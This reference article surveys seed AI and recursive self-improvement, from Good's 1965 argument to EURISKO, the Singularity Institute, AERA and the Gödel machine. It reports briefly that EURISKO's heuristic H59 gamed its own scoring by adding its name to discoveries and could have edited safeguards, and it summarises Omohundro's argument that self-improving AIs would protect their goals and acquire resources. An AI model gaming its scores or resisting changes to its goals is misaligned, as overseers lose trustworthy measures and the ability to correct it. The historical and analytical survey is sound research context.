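# Organisations and research groups working on self-improving AI and seed AI

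## What seed AI and recursive self-improvement mean

A seed AI is an AI system that starts with modest ability and is designed to understand and improve its own workings. In theory, it could use each improvement to find the next, and end up far beyond anything its programmers could have built directly. This process is called recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI improves AI systems over repeated rounds, including their ability to make further improvements. The idea dates back to the 1960s. By the autumn of 2026, leading AI companies were describing RSI as close, though they did not all mean the same thing by it.

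### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, put the classic argument in print in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits the paper with the idea that people later called the technological singularity. The argument has four steps:

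1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Step 3 follows fairly well if we add Good's unstated premise that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine. If the machine is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their best design, which is the machine itself.

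Step 4 is harder to defend. For an explosion, the second machine has to design a better third, the third a better fourth, and so on, and the improvements must not shrink so fast that the series levels off. Good gives no reason in this passage why the improvements should stay large. J. S. Hall makes a related point about a less capable machine. Suppose that people can, given enough time, build an AI that is their equal. That AI could then build another equal, but it does not follow that either the people or the AI could keep improving themselves without limit.

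Good's intelligence explosion begins only after people have built a machine smarter than themselves. Good expected that to require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both, so the paper proposes a theory of how the brain represents memory and meaning.

### Seed AI, and how a laboratory differs from it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who worked at the Singularity Institute, proposed starting with a much less intelligent program. *Seed AI*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, credits him with the term and defines a seed AI as an artificial general intelligence that improves itself "by recursively rewriting its own source code without human intervention". The program would probably have minimal intelligence at first, but after many iterations it would reason at least as well as a human. The programmers' task is to get the starting conditions right so that the program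 can do the remaining development itself.

The term "seed AI" was in use by November 1999, when Yudkowsky disputed another writer's comparison of seed AI with the evolution of life in a mailing-list post, *Re: AI* (1999). It also heads a section of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky's work on how to design a benevolent AI. The comparison with evolution is incomplete, since natural selection tries variants blindly, whereas a seed AI would change a piece of its code based on an understanding of what that piece does.

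The depth of the changes also matters. People improve their ability to learn through study and practice, but nobody has rewritten the brain that does the learning. In *Re: Seed AI milestones*, a 2002 exchange with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel treated this as a separate kind of self-modification, in which the low-level learning algorithms stay fixed while higher-level material changes. A full seed AI could also change those low-level algorithms.

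In most of what companies now call RSI, the current model helps to build a new model rather than editing itself. It writes code, prepares data and helps to run experiments, and then staff and models together launch the training run that produces the new model. The current model could not rewrite itself simply by editing a file, because most of its ability lies in a vast number of numerical settings that training produced and nobody wrote by hand. Each round therefore also depends on chips, data and people.

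John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026). Schlak (2026) reported in July, in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, that no AI could yet create a complete, improved copy of itself, although AI could already optimise small parts of its own software, such as snippets of code that affect how fast a model trains.

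### Four claims inside the seed AI hypothesis

The seed AI hypothesis is the claim that a modest starting system could reach superhuman ability mainly through its own improvements to itself. It combines four claims, and any of them could be false while the others are true. (The division into four is this reference's own.)

1. The improver can be improved. The system can make changes that raise its ability to make further changes, and not just its performance at some other task.
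2. Gains do not fade. Each round leaves the system able to make another gain of similar or greater size, at a cost it can still afford.
3. A modest start is enough. The system does not need to match a good human researcher before the process gets going.
4. Little outside help is needed. Most of the gain comes from the system's own work, and not from human ideas, new human data or ever larger supplies of hardware.

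A program can improve itself once and then stop improving, as an optimising compiler does. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can execute, and an optimising compiler also makes those instructions run faster. Suppose a programmer builds an optimising compiler with an older tool, and it takes 60 seconds to compile its own source code. The result is a faster copy of the compiler, which can do the same job in 40 seconds. This is self-improvement in the ordinary sense. But when the faster copy compiles the same source code, it applies the same optimisation rules and produces the same instructions, so the new copy and every later copy also take 40 seconds.

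The compiler fails on the first claim because it got faster but kept the same optimisation rules, which it uses to find improvements.

Suppose instead that the compiler could invent new rules. It might still fail on the second claim. If the first new rule saves ten seconds, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on, the total saving never exceeds twenty seconds, however many rules the compiler invents. Gains might fade like this because the easy improvements run out first, or because computation itself limits self-improvement. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sets out to analyse those limits. Determining whether gains in real AI research fade this way requires growth models and data.

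Good's argument relies on the first two claims but not the third, since it starts from a machine that already outclasses everyone. Today's large laboratories are in a somewhat similar position, because their models have learned from enormous amounts of human writing on very expensive hardware. A laboratory that speeds up its research with its own models therefore provides some evidence for the first claim but hardly any for the third. The fourth claim is disputed even for these laboratories. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Matthew Barnett, the co-founder of an AI start-up, on the "data and compute bottlenecks" in the way.

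### The parts of a modern system

Five terms are enough to describe most attempts at self-improvement since language models became useful.

The base model is the trained neural network. On its own, it takes in text or other data, produces an output and then stops. The scaffold is the ordinary program around the base model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Together they make an agent, which can act over many steps, for example by writing a program, running it, reading the error message and trying again. The evaluator is the automatic test or score used to decide whether to keep a proposed change. Compute is the computing power needed to train, test and run all of this.

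In one round of self-improvement, an agent might rewrite part of its own scaffold, such as the instructions for searching a large codebase. The altered agent then attempts a few hundred programming problems, and the evaluator counts the correct solutions. If the count has gone up, the new version replaces the old one and the next round starts from there.

The base model does not change during that round, which is close to Goertzel's case of fixed low-level learning. This approach is popular because a scaffold is readable code that an agent can change and test quickly. Changing the base model requires training, which for a large model takes far more compute. Even enthusiasts accept compute as a limit. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on self-improving AI for more than three decades, told Schlak that "the only limits are the speed of light and the available computing power".

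The self-improvement loop depends on an evaluator that scores the agent. If the test problems are a poor guide to what people want from the agent, repeated rounds will make it better at the test problems but not necessarily at what people want. Much research has no automatic score. Zitong Yang, who wrote a Stanford doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, sees this as the main gap. Schlak reports Yang's view that an AI that cannot tell whether its latest product is good or bad may stop after the first loop. Yang's other reservation is that humans still set the goals by deciding which part of the code the AI should improve.

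### Phases of AI research and levels of automation

A laboratory does many things besides writing code, so "how much of AI research does AI do?" needs a list of tasks before it can have an answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, published a first attempt in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) takes its name from O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 occupations in the US economy. It breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists the six phases into which the tasks fall, and they mean roughly this:

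- Decide: choose which questions and projects deserve people and compute.
- Design: turn a question into a planned experiment or system.
- Build: write the code and prepare the data and tests.
- Run: carry out training runs, keep the hardware working and put models into service.
- Analyse: work out what the results mean.
- Communicate: write up the findings and pass them on.

Much of the disagreement about automation concerns "research taste", the skill of choosing which problems, experiments and results deserve effort. Taste matters most in making decisions and analysing results, so Epoch AI split the tasks that involve it into smaller ones, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe.

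Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, later applied the scale to its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A Chinese news report on that work, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), uses the labels AL0 to AL5 and compares them to the levels for self-driving cars.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
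|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | Everything |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive, and review everything |
| AL3, collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
| AL4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve |
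| AL5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

A hypothetical example illustrates the upper levels. A laboratory wants to know whether removing near-duplicate web pages from its training data produces a better model. At AL3, a researcher decides what counts as a near-duplicate and which models to compare. The AI writes the filter and starts the runs when told to, and the researcher reads the results and chooses the next run. At AL4, the researcher makes one request, asking the AI to find out whether removing near-duplicates helps, and the AI plans the comparison, runs it and drafts a conclusion. The researcher checks in once or twice, may object that the test models are too small, and approves the result. At AL5, the AI does all of that and changes the laboratory's data pipeline based on the result, without anyone checking the work before it takes effect.

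The move from AL3 to AL4 may matter more than it appears to, because that is when people stop making most of the decisions. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the risk as a shift to AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its ratings are subjective and have other limits. Nobody knows which tasks AI must take over before an intelligence explosion could start, and some tasks may disappear. For example, AI systems with other ways to exchange information might not need to write each other memos. Future AI might also make progress by routes that do not resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would not cover. Each level applies only to a single task, so a laboratory could reach AL5 on nine tasks out of ten and still depend on people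 to decide what to try next. It would not have a closed loop, which is a cycle of AI development that runs from idea to improved system without a human step.

### Weak and strong senses of the term

Companies use "recursive self-improvement" in a strong sense, for the closed loop, and in a weak sense, which only requires AI to contribute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the strong sense, applying the term to an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds, "We are not there yet". The Associated Press found that some leading companies count "any feedback from AI on model improvement". The programmer Simon Willison's definition, used to label a series of blog posts, is also weak because it only requires that "AI systems help train their successors" (Willison, 2026).

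Whether RSI already exists depends on which sense is meant. In the weak sense it has existed for years, as Thickstun's remark about models writing code for their successors implies. AI that only assists with a few tasks, at AL2, would qualify. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, as writing that it sees "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems". This is easiest to read in the weak sense, since people still direct the company's research. The strong sense would require something like AL5 in all six phases. As of August 2026, Anthropic had no AL5 work among the tasks it measured, according to IT之家. In October, Owen and Bye (2026) judged in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI was "far from automating AI R&D", and named the ability to carry a research project from start to finish as an obvious gap.

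One company can use both senses. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that RSI had begun across the industry, according to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). The company had earlier written "We are not there yet". The two statements are compatible if Amodei meant the weak sense and the company meant the strong one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". The phrase "without human oversight" would be largely redundant if the term already excluded human involvement.

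Even the strong sense does not imply Good's conclusion. An AI meets it by designing one successor with no human help. That successor might be only slightly better, and the one after that no better at all, in which case improvement would stop, as it does with the compiler that stays at 40 seconds.

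## Early programs meant to understand and improve themselves

In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, began work on a program that could change the rules it used to find improvements, unlike an optimising compiler. Later groups tried to build a complete mind that would take over its own development, and most made less progress than he did. All of them wrote their starting programs by hand, so their work is a closer test of the original seed AI idea than anything built on a large language model.

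### AM and its falling hit rate

Lenat's first discovery program, AM (Automated Mathematician), earned him a doctorate. According to Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections, and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to look for examples of any new concept. Another was to make a more general version of a concept that had few examples. Lenat gave AM no theorem to prove. It edited and combined concepts, and used its heuristics to rate how interesting the results were.

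Each concept had a definition, a short piece of LISP code that checked whether something was an example of the concept. AM made new concepts by editing this code. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, gives the example of "set of sets", whose definition checks that something is a set and that each of its elements is also a set. If AM replaced "set" with "list", the code defined lists of lists, a different but still sensible concept.

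*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) traces how edits like this took AM from lists to numbers. One heuristic produced an operation that made any two lists of the same length identical by replacing every element with the symbol T. Lenat named these lists of Ts "numbers". AM then restricted its list operations to them, which gave it addition and multiplication. From there it reached divisors, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved statement that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

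After about 200 discoveries, AM began to run out of good concepts. Lenat told Johnson that the share of good concepts, the "hit rate", fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and that AM was defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat first attributed this to AM having moved on to arithmetic with heuristics suited to sets. Adding a few new heuristics by hand raised the hit rate slightly, which is only weak evidence for that explanation.

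AM could add new concepts but could not change its heuristics, so it was not a test of whether the part of a program that makes improvements can itself be improved. It did show how quickly gains can fade when that part stays the same.

### EURISKO and heuristics that edit heuristics

Lenat's answer was EURISKO, which stored both heuristics and concepts as "units", records divided into named slots. A heuristic's slots held its conditions and actions, along with information such as who or what had created it and a "Worth" between 0 and 1,000. Because heuristics and concepts had the same form, a heuristic for modifying concepts could also modify heuristics, including itself.

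Lenat describes one such round in detail:

1. A heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times. Another heuristic recommended generalising anything with a record like that, so EURISKO added the job to its list of tasks.
2. H12 had a quick test for whether it might be relevant, made of several conditions joined by AND. EURISKO created a copy that joined them with OR.
3. The copy passed its quick test much more often, but it turned out to be truly relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it.
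4. EURISKO then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One said never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. EURISKO tried them out cautiously, kept records, and retained that one and a variant of another.

In response to its own experience, the program changed the rules it used for making changes, which makes it a real, if tiny, case of an improver improving itself.

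In about 500 hours on elementary mathematics, EURISKO considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. Only 11 of those were valuable new heuristics, and Lenat regretted that none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory.

EURISKO was less successful at changing deeper parts of itself. Lenat had represented its main control loop as units so that the program could rewrite it, but its attempts to do so "always resulted in bugs". EURISKO also edited some of its ordinary code. LISP has two tests for equality, a fast, strict one called EQ and a slower, more general one called EQUAL, and EURISKO tried replacing EQUAL with EQ in its own functions. This occasionally helped, but most of these replacements were "downright bugs" because the two tests do not always give the same answer.

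### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Players had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet, following more than a hundred pages of rules about armour, engines, fuel and weapons. A fleet could contain up to 100 ships, with around 50 design choices for each, so nobody could check every possible design. Lenat entered the rules as 146 units and supplied a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships.

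EURISKO simulated a battle between two fleets, compared the winner with the loser, and proposed general rules to explain the result. It checked these rules against past battles, designed new fleets to distinguish between the rules that survived, and used the winning rules to guide further changes. It repeated this process over about 10,000 simulated battles.

EURISKO's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most of the human entrants in the 1981 national championship brought about 20 ships, each with one huge gun. In a typical battle the opponent sank more ships in each exchange of fire but ran out of ships first. EURISKO's fleet won the tournament, although neither Lenat nor anyone else connected with the program had played the game before.

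The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with fast ships that had no armour. The organisers then told Lenat they would end the tournaments if EURISKO won in 1983, so he stopped entering.

The second win is more interesting for seed AI because, if Lenat's account is right, EURISKO's earlier discoveries made it faster at finding later ones. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came out a week or so before the event, and that a week would not have been enough in the first year. By 1982 EURISKO could still apply heuristics from its earlier work. One was that the right design is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme, and this quickly led to a ship with practically no defences that filled a key role in the new fleet.

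About every 12 hours of machine time, Lenat read through EURISKO's results, deleted heuristics that looked wrong and rewarded ones that looked good. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and EURISKO 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. By 1982 he had also learned a lot about the game, and he describes no comparison run without the learned heuristics, so it's hard to say how much of the speed-up came from the program.

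EURISKO got good at the rules of Traveller, which are not much like naval warfare. A hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit then left 100, which was still enough. Lenat was happy with such loopholes because the aim was to win the tournament.

EURISKO also found a loophole in its own scoring. H59, one of the first heuristics it created, soon had a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited until he looked more closely and saw that whenever EURISKO made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to fix because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could have edited any safeguard that Lenat wrote. He eventually set aside a small core of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

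### Why EURISKO did not keep going

Lenat later gave AM's heuristics less credit for its success. In 1984, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by Lenat and Brown, attributed that success mainly to representation, meaning the language in which a program writes down what it knows. LISP has close ties to mathematics, so basic mathematical ideas have short definitions in it, and a small edit to a short definition often produces another meaningful idea. As AM's concepts became more complicated, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and random edits to code of that length mostly produce nonsense.

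Heuristics had this problem from the beginning. Many early ones had conditions or actions more than a page long, so edits nearly always broke them. Over six years, Lenat split this code across dozens of specialised slots, which cut the average piece from 60 lines to 3, and the edits began to work. The new language soon became inadequate too. By Lenat's count, every seven new heuristics required about one new kind of slot.

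EURISKO could add slots itself but rarely did, and Lenat had done most of the redesign. Its ability to improve itself therefore depended on years of human work on the language it used, which counts against the claim that a seed AI needs little outside help.

Ken Haase, who rebuilt EURISKO at MIT as a program called Cyrano, thought this explanation was correct but incomplete. In an earlier paper, also called *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1986) argues that each round of discovery must produce something that the next round can work on. AM's step from lists to numbers, its most important discovery, failed this test. The heuristic responsible could detect only a few simple relations between lists, such as having the same elements in a different order. AM represented numbers as rows of identical Ts, which had no such structure, so the heuristic could find nothing more in them.

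On this view, a program's gains can fade because its methods no longer apply to the area it is exploring, even though good new ideas might not be hard to find. People in that position invent new methods, which is what Lenat wanted EURISKO to do.

Both explanations are plausible, but neither had been tested much. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that AM's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure for the field because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed.

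In *When Will Machines Learn?* (Lenat, 1989), Lenat argued that learning programs have too little knowledge to learn quickly, since most learning happens at the edge of what one already knows. EURISKO contained perhaps ten thousand pieces of knowledge, a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows. For this reason, Lenat had started Cyc in 1984, a project to enter tens of millions of pieces of common knowledge by hand. He expected Cyc to begin learning mostly on its own after ten years, and jokingly gave the date as September 1, 1994. Cyc did not meet that schedule, and people continued entering knowledge by hand for decades.

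Whatever one thinks of Cyc, the person who had got furthest with a self-improving program had given up on a modest start.

### The Singularity Institute's seed AI

Yudkowsky thought other researchers had abandoned EURISKO too readily. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) argues that Lenat's results "may have been mildly exaggerated" but were still significant and unprecedented. It also argues that the field should have reused the idea of heuristics that modify themselves instead of treating EURISKO as a failed hypothesis.

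Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with the donors Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its purpose was to bring about smarter-than-human intelligence, and *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) names a seed AI as the method. In May 2000 he also published the first parts of a manual for building one, announcing that "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." The manual grew into *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, and *Levels of Organization* developed the theory further.

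The main design idea was that intelligence has no single key. Yudkowsky blamed earlier failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle such as logic or parallel processing would explain everything about the mind. A working mind would need many specialised parts that depend on each other, organised into five levels:

- Code, the ordinary program at the bottom.
- Sensory modalities, which are systems for perceiving a particular kind of thing, as human vision perceives shapes and movement.
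- Concepts, which the mind abstracts from experience.
- Thoughts, which combine concepts into structures.
- Deliberation, the sequences of thoughts that solve problems and make plans.

A seed AI could have a modality for source code, and might then perceive the structure of its own program about as directly as people see a scene. People have no comparable system for code, so programmers must read it slowly as text.

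The first version would be complete but crude at every level, possibly a "complete but imbecilic mind" in Yudkowsky's words. The argument for starting there is that even slight general intelligence becomes a tool for building more. Evolution could not work this way, because each of its steps has to bring an immediate advantage, whereas a designer can plan an upgrade that changes several parts at once.

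The seed AI would be weak compared with a person, but Yudkowsky expected it to require tremendous complexity. In a 2002 message, he guessed that 80% of the effort of building one would go into general intelligence, 10% into making it improve itself, and 10% into making it "Friendly", meaning benevolent. By that estimate, people would do most of the hard work before any self-improvement began.

The institute never built its seed AI. The first goal in *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is for each part to work in isolation. The second is for the parts to work together to produce one "choreographed" thought, which the programmers have planned exactly. The institute also planned a programming language, Flare, which Yudkowsky considered necessary for the project. The project was at its very beginning, but Yudkowsky was optimistic about the timetable. Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive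 of AI predictions, quotes a guess from 2001 that the institute's seed AI would reach its final stage "probably around 2008 or 2010".

The institute changed course because Yudkowsky came to think that a successful seed AI could be a disaster. The 2000 plan was for the AI to improve itself until it could decide what to do next, which was a good plan only if a sufficiently intelligent AI would also decide well. *Creating Friendly AI*, a year later, already treated benevolence as something the designers had to build in. If they got it slightly wrong, a system that rapidly gained power over the world might leave them no chance to correct it, so the safety problem had to come first. By the middle of the decade, safety had become the institute's main concern. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and took up the mathematics of how a self-modifying program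 could trust its own changes.

The programme therefore tested none of the four claims. It changed course because of a judgement that success would be dangerous, which is not evidence against the seed AI hypothesis. Yudkowsky still thought an intelligence explosion likely, and defended that view in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

### Novamente, OpenCog and Self-Aware Systems

Ben Goertzel took a similar view of the mind as many cooperating parts, and did produce running software. (Yudkowsky wrote *Levels of Organization* for *Artificial General Intelligence*, a collection that Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin.) Goertzel's company Novamente, which started in 2001, aimed to build human-level general intelligence. The system would first learn as a child does, by acting in a simulated world with human teachers. It would rewrite its own learning methods later, once it understood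 programs well enough to do so safely. In 2008 Goertzel and colleagues launched OpenCog, an open-source project that used parts of Novamente's design and code.

Both systems kept their knowledge in one large network of nodes and links. Numbers attached to the nodes and links recorded how strongly the evidence supported a statement and how much attention it currently deserved. Several different methods worked on the same network. One used probabilistic reasoning to draw uncertain conclusions. Another, called MOSES, evolved small programs by varying them and keeping those that scored well. Goertzel hoped that each method would help the others when they got stuck. For instance, a reasoner with too many possible inferences could focus on the statements that currently had the most attention.

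The results were much narrower than the goal. Virtual dogs in online worlds learned simple tricks, such as fetching, from a person's demonstrations and feedback. Researchers also used MOSES to look for patterns in genetic data. These systems learned, but their low-level algorithms, in Goertzel's 2002 terms, stayed fixed. They did not rewrite their learning methods and then learn faster as a result, so this work did not test whether the improver can be improved.

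Steve Omohundro, another computer scientist, started Self-Aware Systems in California in the 2000s to develop software that could understand and improve its own design. It is now known less for any program than for Omohundro's 2008 argument that self-improving AIs with very different goals would still tend to behave alike in some ways, such as protecting their goals from change and acquiring resources. The argument concerns what a self-improving AI would do if someone built one, so it neither supports nor weakens the four claims.

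### AERA and bounded self-improvement

The most developed of the hand-written seeds came from Reykjavik University, where Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson led a European collaboration that included Jürgen Schmidhuber. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes their architecture, AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture). The name refers to how the system produces its own components, runs on its own internal goals and can inspect its own operation. The team intended it to control machines such as robots and power grids in conditions the designers could not fully predict.

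"Bounded" refers to three kinds of limit. The designers give the system a mission with constraints. They also forbid it to rewrite certain parts of itself, especially the part that manages its motivations, since otherwise it might remove the constraints. AERA had this protection from the start, whereas Lenat added protected code only after H59 had shown the need for it. Finally, any real machine has limited time, memory and knowledge, so Nivel and colleagues promise best efforts rather than optimal behaviour.

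AERA's knowledge consists mostly of small "models", each of which links a cause to an effect. The system can use a model in both directions. If it observes the cause, it predicts the effect. If it wants the effect, it adopts the cause as a subgoal. The seed contains a few models, some basic commands and some top-level goals, and the system adds further models as follows:

1. It watches for surprises, which are predictions that fail or goals that succeed when no model predicted the success.
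2. It looks back through recent events for a possible cause, on the rough principle that causes come before effects.
3. It replaces specific details with variables to get a general model. It can also work out simple numerical relationships, as long as they are linear.
4. It uses the new model, tracks how often its predictions are correct, and eventually deletes it if it performs badly.

Nivel and colleagues tested AERA on conversation. Two people sat in separate places and saw each other as animated figures across a virtual table. One interviewed the other about the objects on it, while sensors recorded their speech and movements. An AERA system called S1 observed them and then had to take over either person's role. S1's seed included the goal of pleasing the interviewer, which in practice meant getting the interviewer to say "thank you" or ask a new question.

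For example, S1 might learn from watching the interviewer point at a spot and say "put the cube there". The other person moves the cube to that spot, and the interviewer says "thank you". This meets one of S1's goals, but S1 has no explanation for it. S1 searches the recent events, finds that the cube moved to the spot, and forms a model in which putting an object where the interviewer points leads to thanks. When its own turn comes, it can work backwards from the thanks to plan what to do.

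In the first experiment, S1 learned from several minutes of human interaction involving simple instructions and five coloured cubes and spheres. In the second, harder experiment, the interviewer asked about the properties of objects in a conversation about recycling, using more gestures, more complex sentences and a vocabulary of 100 words. Nivel and colleagues report that the prototype learned to converse with people in real time, using speech and gesture, by observing them rather than by being programmed with the rules of conversation.

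This gives some support for starting small, because a small seed acquired a skill that would have been laborious to write by hand. But the skill was a short, structured interview with a restricted vocabulary, which is far from superhuman ability. S1 also relied on human demonstrations and a commercial speech recogniser.

It is less clear whether AERA improved its ability to improve. Better models gave it better predictions and goals for directing its attention, which could make its learning more efficient. This was a kind of feedback loop, but the procedure for building models stayed as the designers had written it. AERA could also record its own operation and build models of it, which might have let it manage its resources better or turn reliable sequences of models into faster machine code. The recording and modelling worked, but Nivel and colleagues did not use them for self-control in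 S1, and they left the conversion to machine code for the future.

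## Self-rewriting that must first be proved useful

EURISKO judged changes to itself by trying them out. Two groups later studied a stricter rule, under which a system may rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful or safe. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, an AI institute in Switzerland, designed a machine that follows this rule. MIRI, known until 2013 as the Singularity Institute, studied why such a system has trouble proving that it can rely on a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

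### From trial and error to proof

Schmidhuber started with trial and error. In the diploma thesis *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), Schmidhuber argued that no short list of algorithms is enough to explain learning, because a learner needs many strategies for different contexts. The thesis applied genetic programming, which varies programs and keeps those that score well, to genetic programming itself. One level of programs evolved the methods for varying the programs below, and a further level evolved those methods in turn. Schmidhuber (2017) calls this the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI". That is debatable, since EURISKO had been editing its own heuristics for years by 1987.

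In the 1990s the group built learners that could alter their own learning rules. The success-story algorithm occasionally checked whether reward had come in faster since each change, and undid any change that failed the check. The learners solved some hard tasks, but the algorithm could only measure how useful a change had been so far.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, points out that testing is a particular problem for a system whose goal is to maximise reward over its whole life. Fully testing one way of behaving would take a lifetime, so the system could test only one. A proof about the long-term result might take much less time.

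### How the Gödel machine works

The Gödel machine is a design for a program that searches for such proofs about itself. It has five main elements:

1. The initial program. This has two parts that run side by side. One is a problem solver that acts in the environment, and any existing learning algorithm will do. The other is a proof searcher. The machine may eventually rewrite both.
2. The axioms. These are formal statements of how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what the initial program is, what computation costs, how the environment may respond, and what counts as utility. They also include ordinary arithmetic and probability theory. The program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as a program can print its own code.
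3. The proof searcher. It runs many short programs that write proofs. They can build a proof only from the axioms, the permitted rules of inference and time-stamped readings of the machine's own memory, so an invalid step cannot get in.
4. The target theorem. The searcher pairs each proof with a candidate program that would carry out a rewrite. It is looking for a proof that running this program would be better than carrying on as before.
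5. The switch. Once the searcher has such a proof, a checking routine confirms that there is still time to act on it, changes a single bit from 0 to 1, and hands control to the candidate. The candidate may then rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher, the axioms and the utility function.

Utility is typically the total reward that the machine can expect from the present step *t* until the end of its life at step *T*:

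*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r* is the reward at each step and E is the expected value, given what the axioms say about the environment. Time spent on proof search counts as a cost. The target theorem is then an inequality about some moment *t*₁ in the near future:

*u*(switch at *t*₁) > *u*(do not switch at *t*₁)

The machine can prove that the left side is larger without calculating either side. Suppose a candidate rewrite would make part of the proof searcher twice as fast, the rewrite takes a thousand steps, and the machine has a trillion steps left. The proof may be easy even if the machine doesn't know how much reward it will get in either case.

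The searcher assigns each proof-writing program a probability *P*, usually higher for shorter programs, and divides its time accordingly. In round *i*, it runs every program whose *P* is at least 1/2^*i* for 2^*i* × *P* steps. A program with a probability of 1/8 therefore gets one step in round 3, two in round 4 and four in round 5. Every program that could write a useful proof eventually gets enough time to do so.

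### What the optimality theorem promises

Schmidhuber proves that, given a formal utility function and consistent axioms, any rewrite the machine makes in this way is "globally optimal", meaning that switching now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative.

The proof relies on the fact that a machine that does not switch keeps searching, so the right side of the inequality already includes the value of any better rewrite it would find later. If waiting for such a rewrite were worth more, the target theorem would be false, and a machine with sound axioms could not prove it. The same reasoning covers later changes to the proof searcher or the goal. The first rewrite must be useful after accounting for everything it leads to, and the machine can replace its utility function only if the replacement is better according to the current one.

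"Globally optimal" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because it compares a rewrite only with what this searcher would otherwise find. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, or that the gains will be large. It describes an improver that could improve itself in principle, which is the first of the four claims, but gives no reason to think the gains would not fade.

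Consistent axioms are also not enough in practice, because they can still be wrong about the world. If they overstate the capacity of a robot's battery, the robot could prove that a rewrite is useful and then run out of power.

Even with true axioms, the machine would miss some good rewrites. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system of this kind that includes basic arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove, so the machine has to ignore improvements that it cannot prove useful. Schmidhuber replies that if there is no proof of a rewrite's usefulness, "then humans cannot do much either". This is unconvincing, because people constantly adopt improvements that they have tested but could not prove useful.

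### Why nobody has built a practical one

One problem is how long the search can take. Schmidhuber shows that if some program would write the required proof in a given number of steps, the searcher needs at most a constant multiple of that number. But the constant is 1/*P*, where *P* is the probability initially assigned to that program. If *P* halves with each extra bit, the constant for a 100-bit program is 2^100, or about 10^30. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but the original searcher would first have to find a proof that this was worthwhile. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which useful theorems to supply at the start so that the machine need not prove them from scratch.

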